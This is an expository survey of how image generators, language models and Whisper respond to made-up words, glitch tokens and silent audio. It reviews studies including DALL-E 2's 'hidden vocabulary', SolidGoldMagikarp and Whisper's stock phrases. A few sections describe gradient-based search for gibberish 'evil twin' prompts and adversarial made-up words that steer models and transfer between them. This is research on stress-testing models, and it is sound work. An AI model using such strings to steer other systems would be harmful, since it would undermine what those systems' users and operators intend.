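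The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds but called its connection with the writing in the pictures spurious, separating two claims that the debate had conflated. He argued that DALL-E 2 combines letters too crudely to spell, so the "secret words" it draws are random strings that differ each time. But it can compute a "visual equivalent" for any string, and a random string can correspond to a consistent region of the embedding space.

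Bach's reply is a form of the forced-output explanation that can also account for stability across seeds. Every seed should give a bird if the embedding lies well inside the region for birds, but the noise may decide what appears if the embedding lies somewhere with no clear subject. Bach says only that random strings *can* point to consistent regions, not how many do. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* raises the related question of why one phrase gives consistent pictures, another random ones, and a third an even mixture.

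### Embeddings that belong to no word

Bach's reply, like the conjecture about CLIP, assumes that an embedding can lead to a recognizable subject even if it doesn't belong to any real word. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also relies on CLIP, and computed points on the line between the embeddings of two ordinary nouns:

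$$e = r\,e_A + (1 - r)\,e_B$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of prompts for the two nouns, and $r$ sets how close the point is to the first. They did this for 1,000 random pairs of nouns and generated ten pictures from each point. An automatic check, again based on CLIP, classified each picture as showing one of the two things.

At the midpoint, 62% of the pairs gave at least two pictures that showed both things, such as a calf in a cave or a spider with the texture of armor. At $r = 0.1$, close to the second noun, every pair gave at least two pictures out of ten that showed the second noun's subject, but only 15% gave at least two that showed the first noun's. A picture's subject therefore depends fairly predictably on which familiar words are nearby.

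The experiment doesn't show where the embedding of a made-up word lies, since Matsuhira and colleagues chose the points themselves. They also generated images for 242 made-up words, but used a replacement text encoder trained to place such words near similar-sounding real ones. When trained on ordinary image captions, this encoder always placed "calve" near "calf" and never near "cave", because the captions mentioned calves more often. (They treat "calve" as made up, although it is an English verb.) How often words occur in training data can therefore determine where an encoder places an unfamiliar one.

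### How the bird phrase splits into tokens

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggests a reason why CLIP might associate "Apoploe vesrreaitais" with birds. It depends on how CLIP's tokenizer splits the phrase, using a method called byte-pair encoding. For the first word, the steps are:

1. The tokenizer changes capital letters to small ones, so "Apoploe" becomes "apoploe".
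2. It splits the word into single letters, a-p-o-p-l-o-e, and marks the last one as the end of a word.
3. It looks up each pair of neighbors in a fixed list of merges, which its developers made by counting which pairs occur together most often in a large collection of text. It joins the pair that ranks highest on the list.
4. It repeats the third step, joining letters into longer pieces, until no remaining pair of neighbors is on the list. According to *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, this may leave three tokens: "apo", "plo" and "e".
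5. It replaces each token with its number on another fixed list, and CLIP looks up the embedding for that number.

Common words usually become a single token. In the examples from *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a programmer's copy of the tokenizer, "magnificent" is token 10724, but "magnificently" is tokens 9725 and 2922. The tokenizer can't use token 10724 inside a longer word because that token includes the end of the word. Words that look almost the same can therefore have no tokens in common, and words that look unrelated may share some.

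Millière points out that the phrase shares opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver bird families. If captions in CLIP's training data used these names for pictures of birds, training would have linked "apo" and "plo" with birds. The link could be quite strong. Common words have their own tokens, so a fragment such as "apo" probably gets most of its associations from rarer words, including scientific names.

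This learned-association explanation accounts for the subject of the pictures, which the other replies don't explain. It also fits Hilton's remark about species names. But Millière offers it only as a possible cause, and perhaps a partial one. The same fragments occur in words that have nothing to do with birds, and the explanation doesn't cover "vesrreaitais". It would be easy to test by trying other made-up words that begin with "apo" and "plo". If none of them gave birds, the shared tokens could hardly be the main cause.

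The bug phrase has no comparable explanation. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a Twitter user's guess that fragments of the phrase occur with bugs about half the time in the training data and with other animals the rest of the time. That would fit the pictures, but the user made the guess after people had seen them, and nobody had counted how often the fragments occur with each.

Millière also found that some made-up words, but not all, produced the same subject in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, which differ in design, training set and tokenizer. An accident of one training run is unlikely to explain these matches.

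### Crungus

DALL-E mini, soon renamed Craiyon, produced another famous example. In June 2022 the comedian Guy Kelly typed in "Crungus" and got a monstrous, hairy humanoid, which kept appearing when Kelly and others repeated the prompt. Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, was an obvious candidate for the source, but the prompt "Krampus" gave different pictures. Kelly also wondered about orcs and Oderus Urungus, the costumed singer of a heavy metal band.

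The check with "Krampus" shows only that Craiyon didn't treat "Crungus" and "Krampus" as the same word. If the embedding of "Crungus" lies between those of several words, its pictures need not match the pictures for any one of them, just as an armored spider is neither an ordinary spider nor a suit of armor. "Krampus" could therefore still have contributed to the creature, along with words like "fungus" and "grungy".

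### A test of 354 strings

Famous examples are poor evidence of how made-up words usually behave, because people rarely post the ones that give unrelated pictures. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) tests a larger and less selective set of strings in the second of its two studies.

Fraser's study starts from the idea that "Crungus" works because of its parts. Linguists have noticed that some clusters of sounds tend to occur in words with related meanings, such as "cr-" in "crash", "crush" and "crumble". Fraser combined ten such openings with ten middles, such as "-ung-" and "-ash-", and eight endings, such as "-oid" and "-us", and used 200 of the resulting words. Fraser compared these with 100 random pronounceable words, such as "diwoz", 50 strings of consonants, such as "nkblq", and four words with known associations: "crungus",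 "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom".

Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each of the 354 strings, using the prompt "a" followed by the string and the same 16 seeds every time. Fraser then computed a CLIP embedding for each of the 5,664 pictures and found its nearest neighbor, the picture with the most similar embedding. The score for a string $S$ with pictures $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$ is

$$\text{Purity@1}(S) = \frac{\text{number of } x_i \text{ whose nearest neighbor also comes from } S}{16}.$$

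If 5 of a string's 16 pictures have a nearest neighbor from the same string, the score is 5/16, or 0.3125. If the string had no effect on the pictures, the average score would be about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures come from the same string.

| Strings | Number | Mean score | Median score | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.3125 | 7 |
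| Random pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known associations | 4 | 0.672 | 0.6875 | 1 |

The difference between the first two groups is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.00001). The difference between random words and consonant strings could be chance (p = 0.158), so being pronounceable may not help. Scores also vary a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, nearly twice the difference between the means of the first two groups.

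The four known words help show what the scores mean. "Mushroom" had a perfect score, and the other three must have scored 14, 8 and 5 out of 16, in some order, to give the mean, median and standard deviation that Fraser reports for the group. At least one of the ordinary words "goblin" and "fungus" therefore scored 0.5 or less, although the model can surely draw both. A string with a middling score can still have a stable subject, which similar strings may share. For example, a picture of a fungus can have its nearest neighbor among the pictures for some other word ending in "-us".

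A perfect score of 1 can overstate how consistent the pictures are, because eight matching pairs would get the same score even if each pair showed a different subject. For the made-up words that passed the later checks, though, Fraser describes the same subject in all 16 pictures.

### The perfect scores

Ten made-up strings had perfect scores, and Fraser checked whether they referred to anything real. Four of the seven words built from sound clusters failed the check:

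- "Drudgea" gave pictures that looked like news media, apparently because of the Drudge Report, an American news site.
- "Skogum" gave forests, and *skog* is Swedish for forest.
- "Groomus" gave weddings and grooming.
- "Crashor" contains the word "crash".

Both random words also failed. The *gopis* are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna in Hindu tradition, and Coxen's fig parrot is a rare Australian bird.

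Of the remaining three words, "snudgeoid" gave robots that resembled Transformers, "crashax" gave dune buggies, and "broomix" gave a cartoon character in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser describes all three as new visual concepts that the model constructed from sound associations alone.

The check was not consistent, however. If "crash" disqualifies "crashor", it should also disqualify "crashax", and "broomix" contains "broom" just as plainly as "groomus" contains "groom". Applying the rule evenly leaves only "snudgeoid", which shares its ending with "android".

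The way this group was made often produces whole English words. About 25 of the 100 ways to join an opening to a middle give one, such as "sloth", "skunk", "gloom" or "broth". If the same share holds for the 200 words tested, we would expect about two of the seven perfect scorers to contain an English word. Five do: "drudgea", "crashor", "crashax", "groomus" and "broomix". The numbers are small, but they suggest that familiar words inside the made-up ones account for much of the highest stability.

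This makes the comparison between the groups harder to interpret. Fraser writes that the first two groups differ systematically only in their use of sound clusters with known associations. But the first group also contains many more English words, and its words are longer, with five to nine letters compared with three to five in the second. Longer words contain more fragments that the model can use.

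The explanations for the winning words are also doubtful, since they were written after the pictures were generated. For example, Fraser calls "-ix", as in Asterix, arguably the strongest single cluster, because "broomix" produced a comic-book character. Yet words ending in "-ix" had the lowest mean score of any ending, 0.295, compared with 0.452 for the highest, "-ling".

Without the disqualified words, those built from sound clusters would still have a higher mean score than random ones, about 0.36 compared with 0.19. But only strings with perfect scores were checked, so both groups probably still contain words that mean something in some language.

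### Letters without words

*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) gives better evidence that letters alone can affect the pictures. The title refers to a classic experiment in which most people give the name "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a rounded one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor built 324 made-up words, such as "kitaki", from letters that people associate with sharp shapes, and 324, such as "bodubo", from letters associated with round ones. The words follow a three-syllable pattern that rarely produces an English word.

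They had Stable Diffusion draw an object with the shape named by each word, then used CLIP embeddings to measure whether each picture was closer to adjectives like "spiky" and "jagged" or to ones like "round" and "plump". They found strong evidence that the model makes the same associations as people.

This result supports the learned-association explanation without relying on hidden English words. But it shows only an average tendency in one property, shape, and the prompt asked for a shape. "Crungus" gave the same object every time, which a word that makes objects somewhat spikier on average wouldn't necessarily do.

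### The consonant string that worked

The remaining perfect score went to the consonant string "wtxmtb". Fraser calls it an anomaly, probably caused by the way the tokenizer splits the string, and adds that one such result among 50 strings is to be expected. But the expected rate of 2% is just this one result divided by the 50 strings. A perfect score would be practically impossible if the string didn't affect the pictures, so something about "wtxmtb" must have affected them consistently.

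The effect may have come from the last three letters, because MTB is a common abbreviation for mountain bike. If the 16 pictures show bicycles or trails, the string is like "skogum" and "gopis", which looked like nonsense but had a real meaning that the experimenter missed. If they show something unrelated, the string would be the set's best example of Bach's claim that a random string can point to a consistent region.

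Some other consonant strings also had an effect. At least half of the 50 scored zero, so the rest must have averaged about 0.3 to bring the group average to 0.141. Letter clusters that look meaningless may occur in captions as abbreviations, product codes or parts of user names, but nobody has checked whether this explains the higher scores.

### What the scores imply

For a typical random word, at most 1 of the 16 pictures had a nearest neighbor generated from the same word. This counts against any explanation that implies every nonsense word has its own stable subject. If the forced-output explanation means that each input lands in an arbitrary but fixed place, it must also explain why some places give one subject and most do not.

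The fallback explanation is harder to test with these scores. Fraser takes a score of zero to mean that the pictures scatter at random, but it could also mean that the model ignores the string. Suppose it ignores both "nkblq" and "rjrv". Since both strings used the same 16 seeds, each seed gives nearly the same picture for both, so the nearest neighbor of each picture comes from the other string and both strings score about zero. They would also score about zero if every ignored string led to the same default picture, whatever the seed.

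We could tell these cases apart by checking whether the nearest neighbor usually has the same seed, but Fraser does not report this. Simonen and colleagues provide a little evidence against a single default picture. They found that odd prompts such as e-mail addresses produced Midjourney's recurring images too rarely to study.

Learned associations explain more of the pattern than the rival views do. They account for the higher scores of words with familiar parts, and often for what the images show, such as forests for "skogum" and robots for "snudgeoid". Classifier-free guidance could exaggerate even a weak association into a consistent subject. But half of the words built from sound clusters scored 0.3125 or less, so parts with associations are far from enough. The parts may have to suggest the same subject. Fraser makes this argument for "crashax", but only by picking meanings for each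 part that suit a dune buggy.

Under-training is an unlikely explanation here, because short fragments like "apo" or "cr" occur in a great many captions. Overfitting might explain a few strings. Fraser describes the disqualified words as cases of memorization, but thousands of captions presumably mention crashes and grooms, so removing one of them would change nothing. "Coxen" is a better candidate for overfitting, because there may be few captioned pictures of such a rare parrot. But even if its stability came from memorized pictures, the string would have a real meaning that most people don't know.

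### Newer image generators

These results come from one author and one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. Fraser says the three surviving words still need testing on other models. The scores come from CLIP, which also supplies the model's text encoder, and no people judged whether the pictures showed the same thing.

The text encoder may matter a great deal. Daras and Dimakis had already asked whether Google's image generator Imagen, which used a language model instead of CLIP, would also have a hidden vocabulary. Many later generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, combine CLIP with a language model that has its own tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits "apoploe" differently, part of the model's input would lack the shared tokens that could explain the birds.

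Newer models still draw gibberish. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) reports garbled writing from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 for prompts that ask for text without specifying the words, such as "A newspaper reporting news". Anyone could therefore repeat the original DALL-E 2 experiment on these models by typing that writing back in as a prompt. No one appears to have published such an attempt, or a systematic test of made-up words on an image generator released in 2025 or 2026.

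## Language models given rare tokens and gibberish

Most made-up words split into fragments that are common in training data. Some strings, however, have their own token even though they hardly ever occur in the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, from the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and reused for GPT-3.

### How a rare string gets its own token

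Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. As with CLIP's tokenizer, a program repeatedly joins the neighboring pieces that occur together most often. It counts occurrences regardless of source, so a string can become a token because a single source repeats it thousands of times. If the model's training data leave that source out, the token remains in the vocabulary but almost never appears during training.

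*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces the token SolidGoldMagikarp to a Reddit username and other strange tokens to the code of shopping websites. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* describes a similar token that may come from a user with 163,477 posts in a Reddit forum devoted to counting.

The origin of rare tokens is clearest for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of StarCoder2's long tokens to one document, which repeated Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

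Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, describe this as overfitting by the tokenizer. When they trained a tokenizer on code from many projects, it created tokens such as "PHPFHIR", which appeared in only one project. They then changed the training procedure to favor pieces found in many projects, and small language models trained with the new tokenizers had far fewer under-trained tokens.

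Joining pieces step by step also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. A tokenizer may need " Entreprene" to build " Entrepreneur", but it almost never uses the fragment once the longer token exists. *MinGram* (2026) reports that this fragment occurred 16 times in an entire training corpus.

### "Distribute" and "disperse"

In a February 2023 thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one user described how OpenAI's models responded to requests to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT and an older model, text-davinci-003, very reliably produced "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse". A related model, code-davinci-002, often produced both, and models outside this family responded completely differently. The user could use these outputs to match chat models with the base models they came from.

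This is one person's report, but it fits the prediction from the formula for very wide networks that separately trained models disagree where training has had little effect. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share their starting weights, so they may give the same answer.

Rare tokens don't always give stable outputs. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that many of them made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. This was probably because the top two tokens had almost the same probability, so tiny rounding differences could change which ranked first.

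The answers aren't always arbitrary. Willison reports that GPT-4 treated the token " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Two of these contain the letters j, d and l, so the model had probably learned something about the token's spelling.

### Finding rare tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens without the training data. In most models, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training either keeps its small starting values or shrinks toward zero because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each training step. The length of an embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is therefore a rough measure of how much training the token has had.

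Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to write them, which requires a different measure. At every training step, the model learns to lower the probability of tokens that don't come next. Tokens that never come next all get pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference $u$, and compute the distance of each token's embedding $e$ from it:

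$$1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so a low value suggests an under-trained token.

This also helps explain why a model can't repeat such a token. The input embedding contains little information about the string, and training has pushed the probability of writing the token close to zero. The model therefore has to write something else, as in the forced-output explanation.

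To confirm their candidates, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% for every prompt. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they also compared their measures with actual token counts and found a strong correlation across the whole range, from unused to very common tokens. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, 191 tokens failed the repetition test, and 175 of these were among the 2% they had selected using the model's weights.

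Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The totals ranged from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Google's smallest Gemma model. Models that reused a tokenizer built for other data tended to have more. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had 10, while OLMo, which used nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, had over 170. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2.

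### Too little data, not too close a fit

Although the tokenizer overfitted its sample, the model underfitted " SolidGoldMagikarp" because it had hardly any training examples of the token. Its response, "distribute", therefore isn't memorized, since removing any training example that contains the token wouldn't change the answer.

The remedies also differ, because longer training on the same data tends to make overfitting worse, while an under-trained token needs more training. In *To See the Unseen* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 on reasoning tasks that used various tokens as symbols. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were ordinary adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps to do similarly well with tokens it had never used before.

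Between these extremes, a token that occurs in only two or three documents could be both under-trained and tied to memorized text, because the model is trained on it only in those documents.

### Rare tokens in current models

Newer models still have untrained tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. Each model's vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that a character without its own token can be split into bytes. Thirteen byte values can never occur in valid text, and in all four models exactly the tokens for those 13 values still had their starting values.

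The other bytes matter more for nonsense inputs. Under the training mixtures that Zhang and colleagues assumed, a typical byte used for splitting rare characters occurs about 19 million times per trillion training tokens, and its embedding is as long as those of common tokens. The model can therefore receive an unfamiliar character as a sequence of well-trained tokens, so an exotic-looking input isn't enough to show that under-training caused a strange response. Under-training could explain the Maori prophecy only if Google's system had too little data on "dog", which seems unlikely.

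Embedding length is only a rough guide to how common a token is. Zhang and colleagues found that above a certain frequency, which differs between models, more common tokens no longer have longer embeddings.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger problem in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. But a model can know a word well without knowing how many letters it has, so most of these tokens may not be under-trained.

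Tang and colleagues give better evidence that tokens themselves cause many of the failures. They replaced each failing token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text, which fixed 85% of the failures on average. For example, one model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer after the replacement. The choice of replacement mattered. They had searched for the best one for each token, and simply splitting the token into the two pieces that were last joined to form it fixed only 38 to 44% of failures in the three models where they tried it.

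### Gibberish that works like a normal prompt

Gibberish found by automated search also counts against overfitting as an explanation, but in this case because the model has learned a lot about the parts of a string that looks meaningless to people.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with ordinary prompts and looked for strings that would make a model respond in the same way. For each prompt, they collected 100 responses $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ from Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's Llama 2. They then searched for the string $p$ that made those responses most probable:

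$$p = \arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

The search program uses the network's derivatives to list promising replacements for each token, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Melamed and colleagues scored how much each string's effect on the model differed from the original prompt's, with 0 meaning that the model's responses had identical probabilities under both. The gibberish scored 3.7, while a readable guess by GPT-4, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4.

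The string is partly meaningful, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and *két*, which is Hungarian for "two". Many of the searches began from GPT-4's readable guess. Those searches beat the guess for 92 of 100 prompts, compared with only 54 for searches that began from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues found that the strange tokens in gibberish prompts were not just filler, at least in the models used to find them. When they replaced one token at a time with a marker for "unknown", the responses generally changed more for the gibberish than for the original prompts. They had expected the responses to gibberish to depend mostly on a few meaningful tokens.

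### How often the strings worked on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings found with Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna itself. The strings therefore worked about as well on some models as on the one used to find them. But these searches had started from readable guesses, and a capable model could answer many of the strings using only the readable words left in them.

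Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included a comparison that helps with this problem. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted exclamation marks, and then searched for a string from which two models, Vicuna and Mistral, could reconstruct the original. They then asked five other models questions about the content. Some texts described invented things, so the models couldn't already know the answers, and others were simple math problems. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

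| Version of the text | Invented facts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Machine-found string | 80% | 54% |

The search added about 26 percentage points in both tasks, so its output contained something useful to the other models beyond the shuffled words. But much of the effect still depended on the original words. Removing one of them generally changed Llama 3's internal state more than removing one of the added tokens did. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse.

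### Why transfer points to shared associations

Separately trained models have different weights, so a string that depends on an accident in one model's weights should usually fail on another. A string that works on both must use something they have in common. That could be associations learned from similar web text, such as between *két* and "two", or a tokenizer that splits the string in the same way. Some of the models are also closely related. For example, strings found on Vicuna that also work on Llama 2 are weak evidence of these shared features, because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

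Melamed and colleagues held the data and tokenizer constant by using Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Their searches started from arbitrary tokens, with no help from GPT-4. Strings found with larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but those found with smaller models worked less well on larger ones. We would expect this transfer if the models shared associations, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer. Shuffling the tokens also changed the Pythia models' responses less for the found strings than for ordinary text, which suggests that the tokens work partly as an unordered set of cues.

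Shared memorized passages probably do not explain this transfer, because Melamed and colleagues matched 100 different responses to each prompt rather than one fixed text.

### Gibberish met by chance

Strings found by an optimizing search are weak evidence about nonsense that someone types by accident. Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, so strings that work like a request about soil could be extremely rare even though a search found one. Like the adversarial digits that Kang and colleagues tested, these strings are unusual because a program chose them for their strong effect. Most of Fraser's random words, which nobody had selected this way, had little consistent effect on an image generator.

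*Spurious Prompts* (2026), which studies whether irrelevant text can steer language models, gives a hint about newer models. It instructs prompt writers to mix gibberish with English and warns that a model will fail the task if the prompt is entirely gibberish, though it offers this as advice rather than a measured result. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether machine-found strings still transfer between the leading models of 2026.

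Current models can still respond strangely to inputs with almost no content. In July 2026, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported that when users sent Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below" followed by a dash, the model often invented a message a user might have written, then said the user had supplied it. The words are common and no rare token seems to be involved, although Tang and colleagues cite this as a glitch-token case. One user suggested that the model treats the message as unfinished and continues it, according to *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things.

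If so, this is closer to the fallback explanation, because the prompt gives little information about what should come next and the model fills in a typical message. One user got this kind of response about 70% of the time, so it was fairly stable, but the content of the invented messages ranged from stories and proofs to conversations about therapy.

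## Deployed systems: Whisper on recordings without speech and Midjourney on unknown words

A silent recording gives a model even less information than a few words followed by a dash. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper often transcribes such recordings as "thank you" or "thanks for watching". Researchers can download, inspect and retrain Whisper, but OpenAI has never published its training data. The image generator Midjourney produces similar pictures for many unrelated words, and outsiders can't access the model or its training data.

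### How Whisper can return no text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying transcripts. The audio was cut into 30-second segments. The network's encoder turns each segment into embeddings. Its decoder is a language model that generates the transcript one token at a time, using both those embeddings and the text it has already generated.

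Whisper's training data included segments without speech, for which the model learned to predict a special no-speech marker. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) explains that the software by default discards the transcript if the marker's probability is above 0.6. Whisper therefore has a trained way to signal that there is nothing to transcribe. Silence is also a familiar input for Whisper, unlike the word "dog" repeated nineteen times for a system translating from Maori.

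### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. Most were short clips from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube, and about 9,300 were artificial noise or silence. They removed everything labeled as speech, singing or music, set the language to English and had the model always choose the most probable token.

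Of these recordings, 40.3% produced text with at least one letter or number. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. The ten most common outputs accounted for just over half, so Whisper maps many different sounds to a few phrases. In total, 1,270 outputs occurred more than once and covered 67% of cases. The other third consisted of about 40,000 texts that each appeared only once.

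Some outputs clearly depend on the sound. "Meow" made up 0.48% of all outputs, or nearly 600 transcripts. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala list "dog, dog, dog, dog" for barking and "the train is coming up" for a car horn, but also "I'm the best" for a rooster. Learned association explains the barking transcript and probably the horn one, but not "thank you" for a jackhammer.

Barański and colleagues then cut or repeated 200 of the recordings to make clips of different lengths. The last two columns of the table are shares of the clips for which Whisper produced text.

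| Clip length | Gave text | Same text as the original clip | One of the 30 most common outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | – | 76.7% |
| 1 second | 52.1% | 25.3% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 30.8% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 17.8% | 84.6% |

Whisper usually transcribed the same sound differently when its length changed, so Barański and colleagues conclude that the character of the sound alone doesn't determine the text. This is hard to reconcile with any view that each sound triggers its own memorized sentence. The results partly fit the fallback explanation. Whisper pads short recordings with silence to 30 seconds, so a one-second clip is nearly all padding, and most outputs for one-second clips were stock phrases. But the 30-second clips had no padding and produced stock phrases just as often, which is harder to explain by a lack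 of information.

Another experiment used 80 speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly. The researchers added silence or noise before the speech, after it, or both. They then searched the transcripts for phrases from a list of typical hallucinations, which excluded phrases common in ordinary English, such as "thank you". In this experiment, silence, which carries less information than noise, led to more stock phrases. By their figures, Whisper produced a phrase from the list for about 12% of the recordings with added silence, compared with about 5% of those with added noise.

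The share of noisy recordings with a phrase from the list also depended on how the software searched for a transcript. It rose from about 5% to 15% when the software compared five candidate transcripts as it went along, instead of following only the most probable token. We would expect this if the phrases are the most likely complete sentences when the audio gives no evidence for any particular sentence, since a wider search is better at finding them.

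Whisper also invents text when people pause. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 interview clips, many of them from interviews with people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses.

The apparent frequency of the problem depends on the recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips that made large-v3 repeat itself or write words where a separate program detected no speech. The rate was 55% in AudioSet and 0.4% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the parts with speech.

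### Does Whisper have to answer?

Whisper produced no words for 60% of the recordings, apparently mostly because its filter discarded the transcripts, so it may still fit the forced-output explanation. Zolkepli tested three versions of Whisper without the filter on 1,810 recordings of room noise, music and other sounds. Every version produced some text for every recording, even if only a full stop. Large-v3 produced words for 62% of the room noise, 97% of the music and 90% of the other sounds.

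Results on UrbanSound8K, a set of about 8,700 clips of street noise, support the same conclusion. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output as a hallucination and reported a rate of 99.97% for large-v3. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got 76% with the filter at its default setting.

Whisper writes words for recordings without speech because of how OpenAI trained it. Its design doesn't force it to, since the decoder can end a transcript before writing any words. Further training can change this behavior. Zolkepli trained large-v3 on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on recordings with speech, paired with normal transcripts. The best resulting version wrote words for only 2.4% of the room noise.

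Training only on audio without speech can make Whisper worse at transcribing real speech. When Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts, its hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but its error rate on real speech rose to 100%, presumably because it no longer produced any text. A Malay version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested had a milder form of this problem. It produced text for only 9% of the sounds other than music and room noise, but when a recording really contained one of Whisper's stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for large-v3.

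A recognizer with a different design produced text much less often from the start. When Wang and colleagues ran Conformer-CTC-Large on the same street noise, it produced text for 13.5% of the clips. Models of this type label each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank. They need blanks even for ordinary speech, so they get a lot of training in outputting nothing. The two models also had different training data, so we can't attribute the difference to design alone.

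### Subtitles without speech

Many of Whisper's stock phrases resemble text from the ends of videos. Besides "thanks for watching", Barański and colleagues found "subtitles by the amara org community", which made up 0.46% of the outputs, and a transcript credit to Emily Beynon. They attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

Other languages have their own versions. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who reported that Whisper always transcribed complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". German users got a 2017 subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, or "Vielen Dank" ("thank you very much"). Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. When the recording is silent, the language setting is almost the only information the decoder has, so each language could have its own default output.

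These phrases almost certainly come from the training data, since a model would be very unlikely to invent a dated credit to a real German broadcaster. Their frequency in the data wouldn't be enough to explain why Whisper produces them in response to silence. Whisper probably learned that pairing from videos that end with music or silence while a caption thanks the viewer or names the translator. When Radford and colleagues cut such a video into segments, the caption would become the correct transcript for audio in which nobody speaks.

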